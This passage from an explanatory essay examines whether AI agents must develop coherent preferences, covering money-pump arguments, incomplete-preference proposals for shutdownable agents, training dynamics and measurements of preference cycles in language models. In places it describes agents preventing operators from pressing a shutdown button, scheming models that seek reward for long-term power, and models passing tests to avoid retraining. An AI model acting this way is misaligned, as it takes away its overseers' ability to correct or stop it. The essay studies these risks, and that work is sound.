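At the fourth offer, the agent might take the smaller basket. If it turned down the full basket at the third offer, it could end up with the smaller one and could not get anything it prefers to the full one, so it would accept the full basket. At the second offer, it would then be choosing between $48 and the full basket, and it might pick either. If it turned down the first offer, it could end up with $48 and could not get anything it prefers to $49. So it pays $1 at the start, although it could have kept the $50 by refusing every offer.

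Thornley's rule also blocks this money pump. An agent that follows it won't take the smaller basket after turning down the full one, or $48 after turning down $49. It can safely refuse all four offers.

Gustafsson anticipated this kind of escape and argues that rationality doesn't require it. He says the full basket is a sunk cost once it is gone. An agent that has no preference between $50 and the smaller basket can rationally take the smaller basket, whatever it turned down earlier. He accepts that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality did require agents to stick to a plan whenever they had no preference for leaving it.

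This reply is stronger as a philosophical argument than as a prediction about AI. An agent that habitually remembers what it turned down keeps its dollar, whether or not rationality requires the habit. Training that penalized losing the dollar would reward this habit as much as it rewarded complete preferences.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied to Thornley that anyone could supply the missing theorem by adding two money pumps to the complete class theorem. He argued that the penny cycle would establish transitivity, and that his threat to swap incomparable goods in whichever direction suited him would establish completeness. Thornley answered that the penny cycle rules out only cycles, and that an agent following Thornley's rule would refuse the swaps needed to complete the second pump.

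Yudkowsky then said that he cared whether an agent is dominated, not whether a utility function can represent it. He pointed out that a rock isn't dominated either, but only because it wants nothing. He asked for an example of something that steers the future powerfully, avoids domination and still does not look like an expected utility maximiser. Thornley offered an arbitrarily powerful agent with preferences like those over A, A− and B.

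Other participants tried to make the example more concrete. One described an agent that values apples and bananas, and prefers one bundle to another only if it contains more of one fruit and no less of the other. An agent that cannot rank an apple against a banana would not have to turn down free money, because it could still trade its apple for a banana and $10,000. In the shop example, the gap might be a range of prices. The agent would buy the gift basket for less than $30, refuse to pay more than $80, and have no settled view in between. Dealers who buy at one price and sell at a higher one behave similarly, but uncertainty about what things are worth may explain this without any gap in their preferences.

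A critic objected that an agent with a single gap hardly differs from an expected utility maximiser. Thornley agreed, but noted that an agent can have any number of gaps and still avoid dominated strategies, and that an agent with many gaps might behave very differently. He also conceded that if people built the most powerful agent they could, without understanding it well, it might well come close to maximising expected utility. But he rejects the idea that the threat of money pumps would push an agent that started with gaps to close them.

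*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes deliberately training agents to have gaps in their preferences, so that they have preferences only between runs of the same length. A shop agent of this kind would prefer ending a 30-day run with $1,200 to ending it with $1,000, but would have no preference between a run that its owners stopped on day 10 and one that lasted all 30 days. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It should then have no reason to spend resources on avoiding shutdown. The proposal would fail if capable agents inevitably lost these gaps.

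### Bargains inside the agent

The researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell think gaps harm an agent for a different reason. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, describes them as arguing that gaps make agents follow strictly dominated strategies. In a discussion of Petersen's work, Wentworth pictures an agent with gaps as a group of smaller agents, each of which can rank more of the options. The whole agent prefers a change only if it helps at least one member and hurts none.

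Suppose one member of the shop agent's group cares only about profit, and the other only about the number of happy customers. A coin flip will decide which of two opportunities comes up tomorrow. On heads, the agent can earn $100 by upsetting one customer. On tails, it can make ten customers happy by spending $5. If each member vetoes whatever hurts it, the agent will turn down whichever comes up. But the two members could agree, before the coin lands, to accept either one. On average, this would bring the agent $47.50 and 4.5 more happy customers, so both members expect to gain from the agreement.

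An agent that took every bargain of this kind would fill the gaps in its preferences and behave as if it had one exchange rate between money and happy customers. Whereas an agent in a money pump risks losing something it already has, this argument concerns gains that an agent fails to collect. It supports the first step of the argument about AI, since an agent that turned down both opportunities would be following a dominated strategy.

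Petersen answers with a rule for choosing between whole plans. At each point, the agent considers the plans acceptable to it now and picks one that no other such plan beat at an earlier point. In the coin example, turning down both opportunities is worse for both members from the start, so the agent would not adopt that plan.

Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The rule only breaks ties between acceptable plans, so the agent never has to choose against its preferences. The proofs assume that no cycle of preferences includes a strict one, which is weaker than assuming transitivity. The result depends on this particular rule. Under an older rule for incomplete preferences, an agent that carefully reasoned backwards could still end up with a dominated outcome.

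That answers the claim that gaps inevitably lead to dominated strategies. But the rule might still gradually fill the gaps, so that the agent ends up acting as if its preferences were complete. For example, once the shop agent has bought the basket, it will reliably refuse $49 for it, just as it would if it preferred the basket.

Petersen argues that this is not a real preference. A hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water may set off toward the hay, and anyone watching can then predict where it will end up. The prediction doesn't show that the mule preferred hay when it set off, because on another day it might walk to the water.

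The case is harder when options appear that the agent had never considered. If it bought the basket without knowing that the seller took returns, the rule now forces its choice between two things it cannot rank. Petersen proves a limit on how much the rule can restrict the agent's choices, at least in a setting without chance events. Suppose all the options are sorted into groups, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same group but none from different groups. However many choices the agent has faced, its choice will stay open among at least as many options as there are groups. For example, if it can compare sums of money with each other and baskets with each other, but no sum with any basket, then its choice between the largest sum and the best basket stays open.

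Wentworth was not satisfied, because for the shutdown problem he cares about what the agent will do, and little about whether it could have picked another plan at the start. An agent might choose a plan in which its shutdown button stays unpressed, then act from that moment as if it had complete preferences, and stop its operators from pressing the button. In Wentworth's view, the gaps in the agent's preferences still get filled under Petersen's rule, but all at once at the start. Petersen replied that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions meant to prevent this behaviour, but had not yet worked out formally how the rule would combine with them.

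The two sides are partly looking at different evidence. Within one rollout, an agent that has settled on a plan may be indistinguishable from one with complete preferences, but the two could look different across many rollouts. The shop agent might keep the money in some months and buy the basket in others, and still do both if the basket became a dollar cheaper. An agent with complete preferences would do that only by mistake.

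### Would advanced agents avoid every sure loss?

The philosopher Adam Bales mostly criticizes the second step, the claim that advanced agents will not follow dominated strategies. He accepts that there are money pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, though not against those that violate continuity. He asks whether anyone would find it worthwhile to make an AI immune to all of these money pumps.

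Successful organisations are often prone to inconsistent preferences. Suppose a company's board decides by majority vote between plans X, Y and Z. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Alice and Bob outvote Carol to choose X over Y, Bob and Carol choose Y over Z, and Alice and Carol choose Z over X. The board has cyclic preferences, although none of its members does. Many companies still decide this way despite fierce competition, presumably because the cycles rarely cost them much or because voting has other benefits.

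Bales suspects that the benefits of immunity to money pumps are small. To run a money pump, someone has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them, and have the right goods to trade. Gustafsson doesn't address this, because his arguments only require the trades to be possible, and he says their likelihood doesn't matter. Someone determined to exploit an agent can also use lies, threats or better information, and consistent preferences don't protect against any of these. Employees talked Project Vend's shopkeeper into discounts without exploiting any cycle in its preferences.

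Making an agent's preferences consistent also takes effort that could instead go into teaching it to read a contract or spot a fraud. In a detailed model of the world, calculating the best action by expected utility takes an impractical amount of computation, and so does behaving exactly as if one had calculated it. Bales adds that more intelligence might make consistency harder, because an agent that notices more differences between situations has more preferences to keep consistent. Researchers have found that many animals come close to satisfying the axioms that people break.

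An advanced AI might not want to remove its own inconsistencies either. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing a successor. To break the cycle, it could give the successor a preference for A over C. The successor would then pay to trade C for A, even though the original AI prefers C.

Bales concludes that the argument fails as a proof, but he keeps a weaker version, in which making AI systems competent will probably push them some way toward expected utility maximisation. The push should be strongest in situations they meet often, and above all where someone is ready to exploit a mistake. He links a similar idea to Yudkowsky, that an advanced AI might look like an expected utility maximiser in most of its dealings with humans because it would at least avoid the mistakes they could exploit.

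Defenders of completeness can also appeal to simplicity. They argue that anyone who can build a capable agent with gaps in its preferences and a rule for handling them could also build an equally capable agent with complete preferences and no such rule. The second agent would often be simpler, so training might be more likely to produce it. This argument doesn't depend on money pumps. Its claim about what training is likely to produce is a guess, based so far more on intuition than on experiments.

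## When training would penalise inconsistent choices

A possible loss changes an agent only if something responds to it, whether the agent, the people who build it or a competitor that wastes less. For a language model, training is the most likely to do so. But training may not penalise an inconsistency that would lose an agent money in a philosopher's example.

### Grace's argument for a force toward coherence

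*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes three ways that losses from inconsistent choices could make AI systems more consistent. An agent might notice that it is wasting money and revise its own preferences. Its makers might revise the agent, either by design or by selecting whatever succeeds. Or consistent agents might outcompete inconsistent ones.

Shah objects that any behaviour fits some utility function. Grace replies that coherence can matter without ruling any behaviour out, because it can make some behaviour more likely. She also argues that an agent's coherence depends on its actual preferences as well as on how its actions look from outside.

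Suppose an assistant agrees to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts an upgrade to $7 a week that adds morning classes, and then a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. These choices could be consistent if the assistant preferred exactly this sequence. But if it favours better memberships and lower prices and weighs them differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards, and it or its makers have a reason to make it weigh them consistently.

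Grace expects repairs like this to leave an agent much as it was, but less conflicted. An agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to end up wanting some intricate sequence of trades for its own sake. Since the repaired agent wastes less, it more effectively pursues what it already wanted. Grace therefore thinks that whatever pushes agents toward coherence probably also makes them more goal-directed.

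The argument applies only if the agent already cares about something, because a system without preferences has nothing to lose by its own standards. Shah accepts that pressure for consistency could turn weak goals into strong ones, but he denies that intelligence alone guarantees even weak goals. Richard Ngo objects that nobody has explained what an internal preference is, apart from a tendency to behave in certain ways. He compares expected utility to health points in a video game. Someone could prove theorems about health points, but those theorems would be a poor guide to designing an artificial liver.

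Even an agent that cares about something may not correct its inconsistent preferences. According to AI Impacts, it would have to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough from it to make fixing it a priority, treat the loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences. Grace notes that people still make inconsistent choices between gambles after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution.

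### What a gradient needs

Training can remove an inconsistency that the language model itself doesn't detect. It adjusts the model's weights along a gradient, the direction in which a small change would most improve the score. This process removes an inconsistency only if the inconsistency occurs during training, lowers the score there, and can be corrected in a way that carries over to other situations. If the correction doesn't carry over, the model learns to handle only the cases it was trained on.

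Suppose the shop agent has cyclic preferences among three suppliers. The cycle affects 1 in every 1,000 episodes and lowers the reward by 3% in those episodes. If a normal episode earns a reward of 1, the cycle lowers the average reward by 0.001 × 0.03 = 0.00003. A better way of writing to suppliers that raised every reward by 1% would increase the average by about 0.01, which is more than 300 times the loss from the cycle.

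Luck can also hide a loss this small. In the earlier group of four rollouts, the average balance was $1,000 with a standard deviation of $200. A 3% loss is $30, which lowers a rollout's advantage by 0.15, while luck and other decisions routinely move it by 1 either way. The effect would stand out clearly only after about 180 affected rollouts, or about 180,000 rollouts in all. With far fewer, training could strengthen the cycle by chance. Longer tasks might help by giving the agent more opportunities to lose money this way.

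The attempts also have to differ. If every rollout in a group makes the same wasteful trades, the waste lowers all their scores equally, so none scores below the group average because of it. Groups with no differences in score can be common. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports that when a model was trained to reason in Japanese without supervised fine-tuning first, an average of 58% of batches had identical rewards throughout.

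It is hard to predict whether a correction will carry over. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that success in one domain with checkable answers doesn't guarantee success in another. But some reasoning habits transfer. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model's best performance on a hard mathematics test rose from 16% to 36% after extra training on logic puzzles, with no mathematics problems. If a habit of checking new trades against old ones transferred as well, training could remove cycles it had never penalised. However, the experiment measured problem-solving and did not examine preferences.

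The Arbital encyclopedia article *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* predicts that strong and general optimisation will remove any inconsistency that people could foresee. Its argument is that a powerful agent can remove any inconsistency simple enough for people to predict, and benefits from removing any that is serious enough for people to notice. The article allows exceptions for inconsistencies that do the agent no harm and for those that the optimisation misses. How many inconsistencies fall under these exceptions depends on what each stage of training scores.

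### Predicting authors who disagree

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text by many people with different tastes. Suppose that 60% of the shopkeepers in the text prefer phone cases to lamps, 40% prefer lamps, and the context doesn't show which kind is writing. The training loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. A model that gives "cases" a probability of 60% and "lamps" 40% has an average loss of 0.67, while a model that gives them 99% and 1% has an average loss of 1.85. So pretraining penalises a settled preference when the writers disagree.

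The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that next-word prediction makes language models exploitable however large they become. He imagines a model that chooses between pairs of actions as if it were unsure which of four rankings was right:

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

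The rankings that put A above B have a total probability of 0.6, as do those that put B above C and those that put C above A. A model that always gives its most likely answer will therefore pick A over B, B over C and C over A. Its preferences are cyclic even though each ranking is consistent, as with the company board in the previous section, so a trader could use a money pump on it.

Goldstein finds a similar problem in forecasts. Suppose a model is considering two events that can't both happen. It gives a probability of 0.4 to a hypothesis on which their chances are 30% and 40%, so the chance of one or the other is 70%. It gives 0.3 each to two other hypotheses, one with chances of 10% and 20% and the other with chances of 20% and 10%, so both put the combined chance at 30%. The model's most likely answers are 30% for the first event, 40% for the second, and 30% for either. If it buys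 a bet that pays $100 on each event at those prices and sells a bet that pays $100 on either, it loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty would average the hypotheses and say 21%, 25% and 46%, which add up correctly.

Goldstein expects this problem to persist with more data and computing power, because a predictor will remain uncertain about the next word. But uncertainty doesn't guarantee a cycle, even when a model spreads its probability over every possible ranking. Suppose it gives 0.4 to the ranking A, B, C and 0.12 to each of the other five. It will then pick A over B, B over C and A over C, each with probability 0.64, and these choices are transitive. A standard result in voting theory implies that if all ways of dividing the probability among the six rankings are equally likely, only about 1 in 16 produces a cycle.

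Chatbots usually pick their answers at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, which makes contradictions easier to produce. With Goldstein's numbers, a model asked once about each of the three swaps would accept all three about 22% of the time. A trader who could keep starting new conversations would eventually get every swap accepted.

Goldstein also concedes that a model could avoid these losses within a single conversation, because its earlier answers are in its context. He distinguishes between treating the underlying model as an agent and treating each conversation as one. The shop agent's month is one long rollout, so his argument mainly concerns inconsistency between rollouts, though it could also apply within the month once the scaffold deletes the record of earlier choices.

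Later training can undermine Goldstein's examples. They need a model's word probabilities to stay spread out, and rewards can concentrate those probabilities on one answer. Goldstein treats later training as irrelevant because a tuned model still assigns probabilities to words. Even a pure predictor could give consistent forecasts if it was continuing the work of a careful forecaster, who would write 21%, 25% and 46%. Next-word prediction therefore makes cycles possible but not inevitable.

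### One score for each response

Preference tuning gives a model a more consistent target. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response y has a score r(y) and the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))).

Scores on a single scale can't form a cycle, even if the judges' preferences do. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example with three judges who, like the members of the company board, have transitive preferences individually but cyclic ones together. On average, they prefer each response to the next in the cycle with probability 2/3. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, so the training target treats them as tied. Some newer methods drop the Bradley–Terry assumption and learn the judges' preferences directly, including any cycles.

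A single score also doesn't guarantee consistent preferences across prompts, because it only ranks responses to the same prompt. Suppose the shop agent has to choose between cases and lamps in one prompt, lamps and mugs in a second, and mugs and cases in a third. A reward model could score "cases" higher in the first, "lamps" higher in the second and "mugs" higher in the third. The agent would then earn full reward for cyclic preferences. Training would discourage the cycle only if the judges compared answers to prompts like these and judged consistently across them.

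Preference tuning may also have a broader effect inside the model. *The Value Axis* (2026) examines a direction in a model's internal activity that reflects whether the model is on the right track. It describes 50 models, each trained with direct preference optimisation to pick one word over three or four alternatives. After training, the preferred word scored higher along this direction, although the training objective did not refer to the direction. The word also scored higher when it appeared in ordinary sentences.

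Berg and Kaiser tested whether an internal good-or-bad signal also guides choices in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026). They found a direction that separates a model's activity on passages about good states, such as contentment, from its activity on passages about bad ones, such as dread. The model then wrote about two meaningless places, with names like "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each. In one version, they ran the finished text through the model again and added the good or bad signal only while it processed the passages about one zone. They then switched the signal off and asked the model which zone it would continue in.

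The text was identical in every condition, so only the stored results of the model's earlier processing differed. Five of the seven models still tended to choose a zone with a good signal and avoid one with a bad signal, and stronger signals had larger effects.

Berg and Kaiser compared four versions of OLMo-2-32B, saved at different stages of training, to find out when this behaviour emerged. The hidden signal had almost no effect on choices after pretraining and a small effect after supervised fine-tuning. The effect became much larger during direct preference optimisation, then shrank slightly during reinforcement learning. The good–bad direction hardly changed after pretraining. Preference tuning seems to have connected an existing signal to the model's choices.

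*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites this result, along with methods that reward consistency directly, as evidence that training is making models more coherent. The result is more relevant to Grace's condition that an agent must care about something, because a model whose choices follow an internal good-or-bad signal has something resembling a preference. Berg and Kaiser also gave OLMo-2-32B a tool for clearing the signal. The model used it on about 35% of turns under a strong bad signal, compared with 4–5% under a good one.

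None of this shows axiom coherence, because the experiment compared only two zones at a time and could not reveal a cycle. The model's response to pleasant wording also grew mainly during direct preference optimisation, so the model may just have become better at picking the nicer option when asked. It is also unclear whether the signal represents the model's own interests, because steering passages about visits by a person called Maya affected the model's choice about as much as steering passages about its own visits.

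### What outcome rewards leave alone

Outcome-based reinforcement learning penalises an inconsistency only as far as it lowers the score. If the shop agent repeatedly sells lamps to one dealer and buys them back for more, it ends the month with less money, and training can discourage the habit. But the agent might also prefer puns to riddles, riddles to limericks and limericks to puns when it writes product descriptions. If all three sell equally well, that cycle doesn't lower its score. Inconsistent moral judgements could also go uncorrected. An agent trained on coding and shopkeeping may never face the cases in which its views about lying conflict. Even if it did, a verifier that checks only the code or the bank balance would not penalise the conflict.

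Training can still change preferences that don't affect the reward. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrate this with a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which the push on each action at each step is

push = probability of the action × (reward for the action − average reward).

Suppose the agent succeeds with a pun 30% of the time, succeeds with a riddle 10% of the time and fails the other 60%. Success earns 1 and failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.4. The push toward puns is 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.18, and the push toward riddles is 0.1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.06. The agent increasingly favours puns over riddles, although both earn the same reward. If two actions start out equally likely, luck in the first few training steps can decide which one the agent ends up favouring.

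Geodesic's researchers don't treat these toy models as proof that language models behave this way. If language models do, training could make an agent's preferences stronger without making them consistent. The agent might come to prefer puns to riddles in one kind of task, riddles to limericks in another, and limericks to puns in a third.

### Which motivations training selects

Training could also lead a model to pursue a single aim across many tasks because that aim earns reward in them, whether or not inconsistency is penalised. The AI safety researcher Alex Mallen describes this possibility in the behavioral selection model, which treats a trained model as a collection of cognitive patterns, or computations that influence its actions. Some are simple habits, such as grabbing trash when it is in view. Others are motivations, which favour whatever actions the model expects to produce a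 particular result. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns responsible for rewarded behaviour.

To predict which patterns will gain influence, Mallen traces the causes and effects of being selected. A coding agent's actions, for example, affect how many tests its code passes and how a reward model rates the work. These results determine its reward, and the reward determines which patterns will still influence the model after release. A motivation gains influence if pursuing it causes the outcomes that get it selected.

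Several very different motivations could do equally well by this standard:

- **Reward-seeking:** the model reasons about what will be rewarded and acts to get it.
- **Scheming:** the model wants something that it can bring about only if it keeps its influence after training, such as long-term power, so it earns reward as a means to that end.
- **A patchwork of motivations:** the model has narrower aims, such as passing tests in coding tasks and pleasing the reader in conversations, which together earn as much reward.

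A reward-seeking model would have a cross-context goal if it sought reward in most of its tasks. A scheming model might have one too, although Mallen notes that its aims could vary with the context. A model with a patchwork of narrow aims might not have one. All three could earn the same reward, so reward alone can't determine which one training produces.

Other influences may determine whether a model develops one general aim or many narrow ones. A general aim might take fewer parameters to represent, but a narrow habit is quicker to apply than reasoning about reward. Pretraining also makes some motivations more likely from the start. A model with only narrow habits may have none that suits an unfamiliar task, while a model that seeks reward can still work out what to do. Varied training might therefore favour a general aim. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, a few narrow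 aims could be enough to earn it.

Developers also test models and retrain them when they find problems. They might offer a model a high reward for harmful behaviour. A simple reward-seeker would take it, but a scheming model would have a reason to refuse in order to pass the test. Testing and retraining could therefore remove one cross-context goal while leaving another that is harder to detect.

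### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* turns the competition between reward-seeking and narrower skills into equations. It divides rollouts into those that contain reasoning about reward and those that don't. In each training environment, the expected reward is

R = p × s + (1 − p) × l,

where p is the probability of a reward-seeking rollout, s is the average reward of reward-seeking rollouts, and l is the average reward of the others. The model calls l the local skill, because it comes from habits that work in one environment but may not transfer well. The difference s − l is the skill gap.

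To keep p between 0 and 1, the model sets p = 1 / (1 + e^−z) and lets training change z. The push toward reward-seeking is the rate at which R rises with z:

dR/dz = p(1 − p)(s − l).

The factor p(1 − p) is small when nearly all rollouts are of the same kind, because training then has few chances to compare the two kinds. If p is 0.01 and the skill gap is 0.2, the push is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.002. If p is 0.5 and the gap is unchanged, the push is 0.05, about 25 times as large.

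Each skill also improves with practice, and at the start 99% of the practice goes to local skill. Suppose reward-seeking rollouts earn 0.7 on average, the others earn 0.5, and the equations use the same learning rate for everything. Local skill will then reach 0.7 before the share of reward-seeking rollouts rises from 1% to 1.01%. By that point both kinds of rollout earn almost the same reward, so training does very little to favour reward-seeking.

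The result can change when the agent trains in many environments. Suppose each environment pushes the agent toward reward-seeking, and a fraction c of that push carries over to each of the others. With N similar environments, the total push in each is 1 + c(N − 1) times as large as with one. If c is 0.5 and N is 1,000, the push grows by a factor of about 500, from 0.002 to about 1.

If local skill doesn't transfer at all, its initial push stays at about 0.25. If both the tendency to seek reward and skill at it transfer, then under the equations reward-seeking takes over most rollouts before local skill reaches 0.6. Dividing a fixed amount of training among the environments would slow both processes equally, so reward-seeking would still take over first.

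The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes for reward-seeking to become dominant. In the simulations, this relationship is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. *Physics of RL* therefore predicts that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, provided that reward-seeking transfers at least as well as the alternatives and has an advantage over them, either because it earns more at first or because the model improves at it faster. A reader pointed out that arithmetic, which doesn't involve reasoning about reward, probably transfers well too.

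Researchers have seen reward-seeking reasoning emerge during real training, but the equations in *Physics of RL* are untested. The paper proposes experiments with small language models but reports no results. Its equations assume that every rollout falls into exactly one of the two categories, that transfers between environments add together, and that either approach could eventually earn a perfect score. They also assume that local skill doesn't improve reward-seeking rollouts. This is unlikely, since an agent that thinks about how a test will score its code still has to write the code. Dropping this assumption would make it easier for reward-seeking to win, because the gap would close more slowly.

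Another objection to Mallen's model is that it omits reflection, in which a capable AI examines and revises its own motivations. The critic expects reflection to be one of the main influences on the motivations of powerful AI systems. Grace similarly suggests that an agent might notice its own waste and correct it. Mallen accepts that extended reasoning could produce preferences quite different from those that training selected, but considers current accounts of how this would happen speculative. The shop agent could correct itself without any change to its weights, for example by writing a note that it had sold lamps to a dealer and bought them back for more. The correction would last only as long as the agent kept the note, unless training also rewarded the reasoning that led to it.

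## How consistent models' choices are

Researchers usually measure axiom coherence by giving a language model two options at a time, recording which one it picks, and looking for patterns that no utility function allows. Their conclusions seem to conflict. One group reports that large models' preferences have almost no cycles, while another reports that no single ranking can explain models' choices.

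### Fitting a utility function

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that models' choices are consistent. The researchers tested 23 chat models on 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike. In each question, the model had to choose between two outcomes by answering "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders, usually ten times each, because a model without a clear preference often picks the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. Averaging over both orders turns this habit into a 50–50 split, which they interpret as indifference.

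A model may answer differently when asked again, so they fitted a random utility model, in which each option has one fixed score plus random noise. In their version the noise follows a bell curve, which can be wider for some options than for others. If option x has a score of μₓ and its noise has a variance of σₓ², then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose an apartment scores 1.0, a kayak scores 0.4, and both variances are 0.5. The fraction is 0.6 / 1, so the model should pick the apartment about 73% of the time.

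This formula fitted larger models better. The chance that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle also fell with scale, to below 1% in the largest models. Random choices would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are cycles. Part of the improvement may therefore come from larger models choosing more decisively.

The researchers also tested gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They fitted a score to this gamble as they would for any other outcome, then compared it with the average of the scores for $100 and for nothing. The two were closer in larger models. This was also true when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, such as for which party will win an election.

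An agent could satisfy every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom and still fail this test. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities come from the gambles an agent accepts, while these scores come from how reliably it picks one outcome over another. The axioms don't require the two scales to match, so a mismatch is only weak evidence against expected utility, though a close match is evidence for it.

Larger models also valued some states for what they lead to. In 20 short scenarios, the larger the model, the more closely its scores for early states matched its scores for the final outcomes those states made likely. The match was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. This comparison resembles Wentworth's test, in which an earlier state is worth only as much as what the agent can reach from it.

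Another result suggests less consistency over time. Models chose between $1,000 now and another sum up to 60 months later, and larger models' choices came closer to a hyperbolic curve, on which value falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Suppose an agent values a future sum at the amount divided by (1 + 0.1 × months). It takes $1,000 now over $1,150 in two months, which it values at $958. But it prefers $1,150 in 14 months to $1,000 in 12 months, because it values them at $479 and $455. If its curve stays the same, it will drop its earlier plan after 12 months and take the $1,000. The axioms allow this reversal because they describe preferences at one time.

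### Testing whether the rest is noise

A random utility model treats any remaining inconsistency as noise around one ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested that assumption on seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. In four tasks of 50 items each, the models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task, in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels.

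Suppose every item has one score and the same kind of noise. If a model picks i over j at least half the time, and j over k at least half the time, then i must be at least as far ahead of k as it is of j. The model should therefore pick i over k at least as often as it makes either of the other two choices. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues measure how far choices fall short of it:

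D = (1 / |T|) × Σ max(max(pᵢⱼ, pⱼₖ) − pᵢₖ, 0).

Here pᵢⱼ is the share of the time that the model picks i over j. T is the set of all triples, each ordered by how often the model picks its items overall, with i first. Fifty items make 19,600 triples.

In one triple from the moral dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Suppose the model makes each of the first two choices 60% of the time and sacrifices the athlete rather than the old woman only 20% of the time. If it followed one ranking with equal noise, that last figure would be at least 60%, so the formula gives a shortfall of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

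Even a model with a single ranking would show some shortfall by chance. To estimate how much, the researchers scored each item by the average share of comparisons it won, known as its Borda count. They then fitted a curve that turns the difference between two items' counts into a probability of winning. The curve could take any shape as long as a bigger lead never made winning less likely. They used it to simulate 1,000 sets of choices, calculated D for each, and checked how often a simulated value reached the real one. In nearly every combination of model and task, the real shortfall was too large to be explained by this kind of noise.

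Mixing different wordings could create such a pattern, so they repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. In every test, the shortfall exceeded the simulated average and the result was significant at the 5% level. Most p-values were 0.001, about the lowest that 1,000 simulations can give. The excess was not always large enough to matter. It was 0.02 percentage points when Qwen 3.6 35B compared cities.

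The test also assumes that every option's score is equally noisy, whereas Mazeika and colleagues let the noise vary between options. Suppose three options score 1, 0 and −0.1, with variances of 1, 1 and 25. Under their formula, the first option beats the second 76% of the time but beats the third only 59% of the time, which breaks strong stochastic transitivity without any cycle. Failing the test therefore doesn't by itself rule out their version. A cycle like the one with the athlete does rule it out, unless the cycle is a sampling accident, because in either version the option with the higher score must win more than half the time.

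### How a ranking can predict well and still be wrong

A single ranking can still predict most of a model's choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted 28 rankings, one for each combination of model and subject area, using the same kind of formula as Mazeika and colleagues. Each ranking predicted more than 85% of the choices left out of the fitting.

A single ranking can predict nearly all of a model's choices even when most items belong to a cycle. Suppose 48 of 50 items are sorted into 16 groups of three, and the model ranks the groups and the two remaining items consistently but has a cycle inside each group. The best single ranking gets one pair wrong in each group, or 16 of the 1,225 pairs, so it is 98.7% accurate. Only 16 of the 19,600 triples are cycles, which is less than 0.1%, but they include 48 of the 50 items. Ignoring these cycles barely affects predictions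 of the model's next choice, but a trader could use any one of them to run a money pump.

Accuracy also ignores how often a model picks its favourite. Suppose the ranking implies that a model will pick the lamp over the mug 60% of the time, but it picks the lamp in 60 of 80 trials (75%). The prediction still counts as correct because the lamp is the favourite in both cases. But chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. A test that combines many such gaps can reject the ranking even if it predicts nearly every favourite.

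### One ranking or several

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's choices combine several rankings, each consistent in itself. They point out that models learn from many authors with incompatible values, much as Goldstein does in arguing that next-word prediction can produce cycles. With the illustrative numbers above, the following mixture reproduces the athlete cycle exactly:

| Share of choices | Order in which the ranking would sacrifice people |
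|---|---|
| 40% | Executive, old woman, athlete |
| 40% | Old woman, athlete, executive |
| 20% | Athlete, executive, old woman |

The second and third rankings put the athlete above the executive, which gives 60%. The first and third put the executive above the old woman, which also gives 60%. Only the third puts the athlete above the old woman.

To look for such mixtures in real choices, the researchers fitted the formula

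P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ))].

Ranking k applies to a share πₖ of the choices and gives item i a score of θᵢₖ. For those choices, αₖ is the probability that the model ignores the scores and chooses at random. With a single ranking and no random choices, this is the Bradley–Terry model used in preference tuning.

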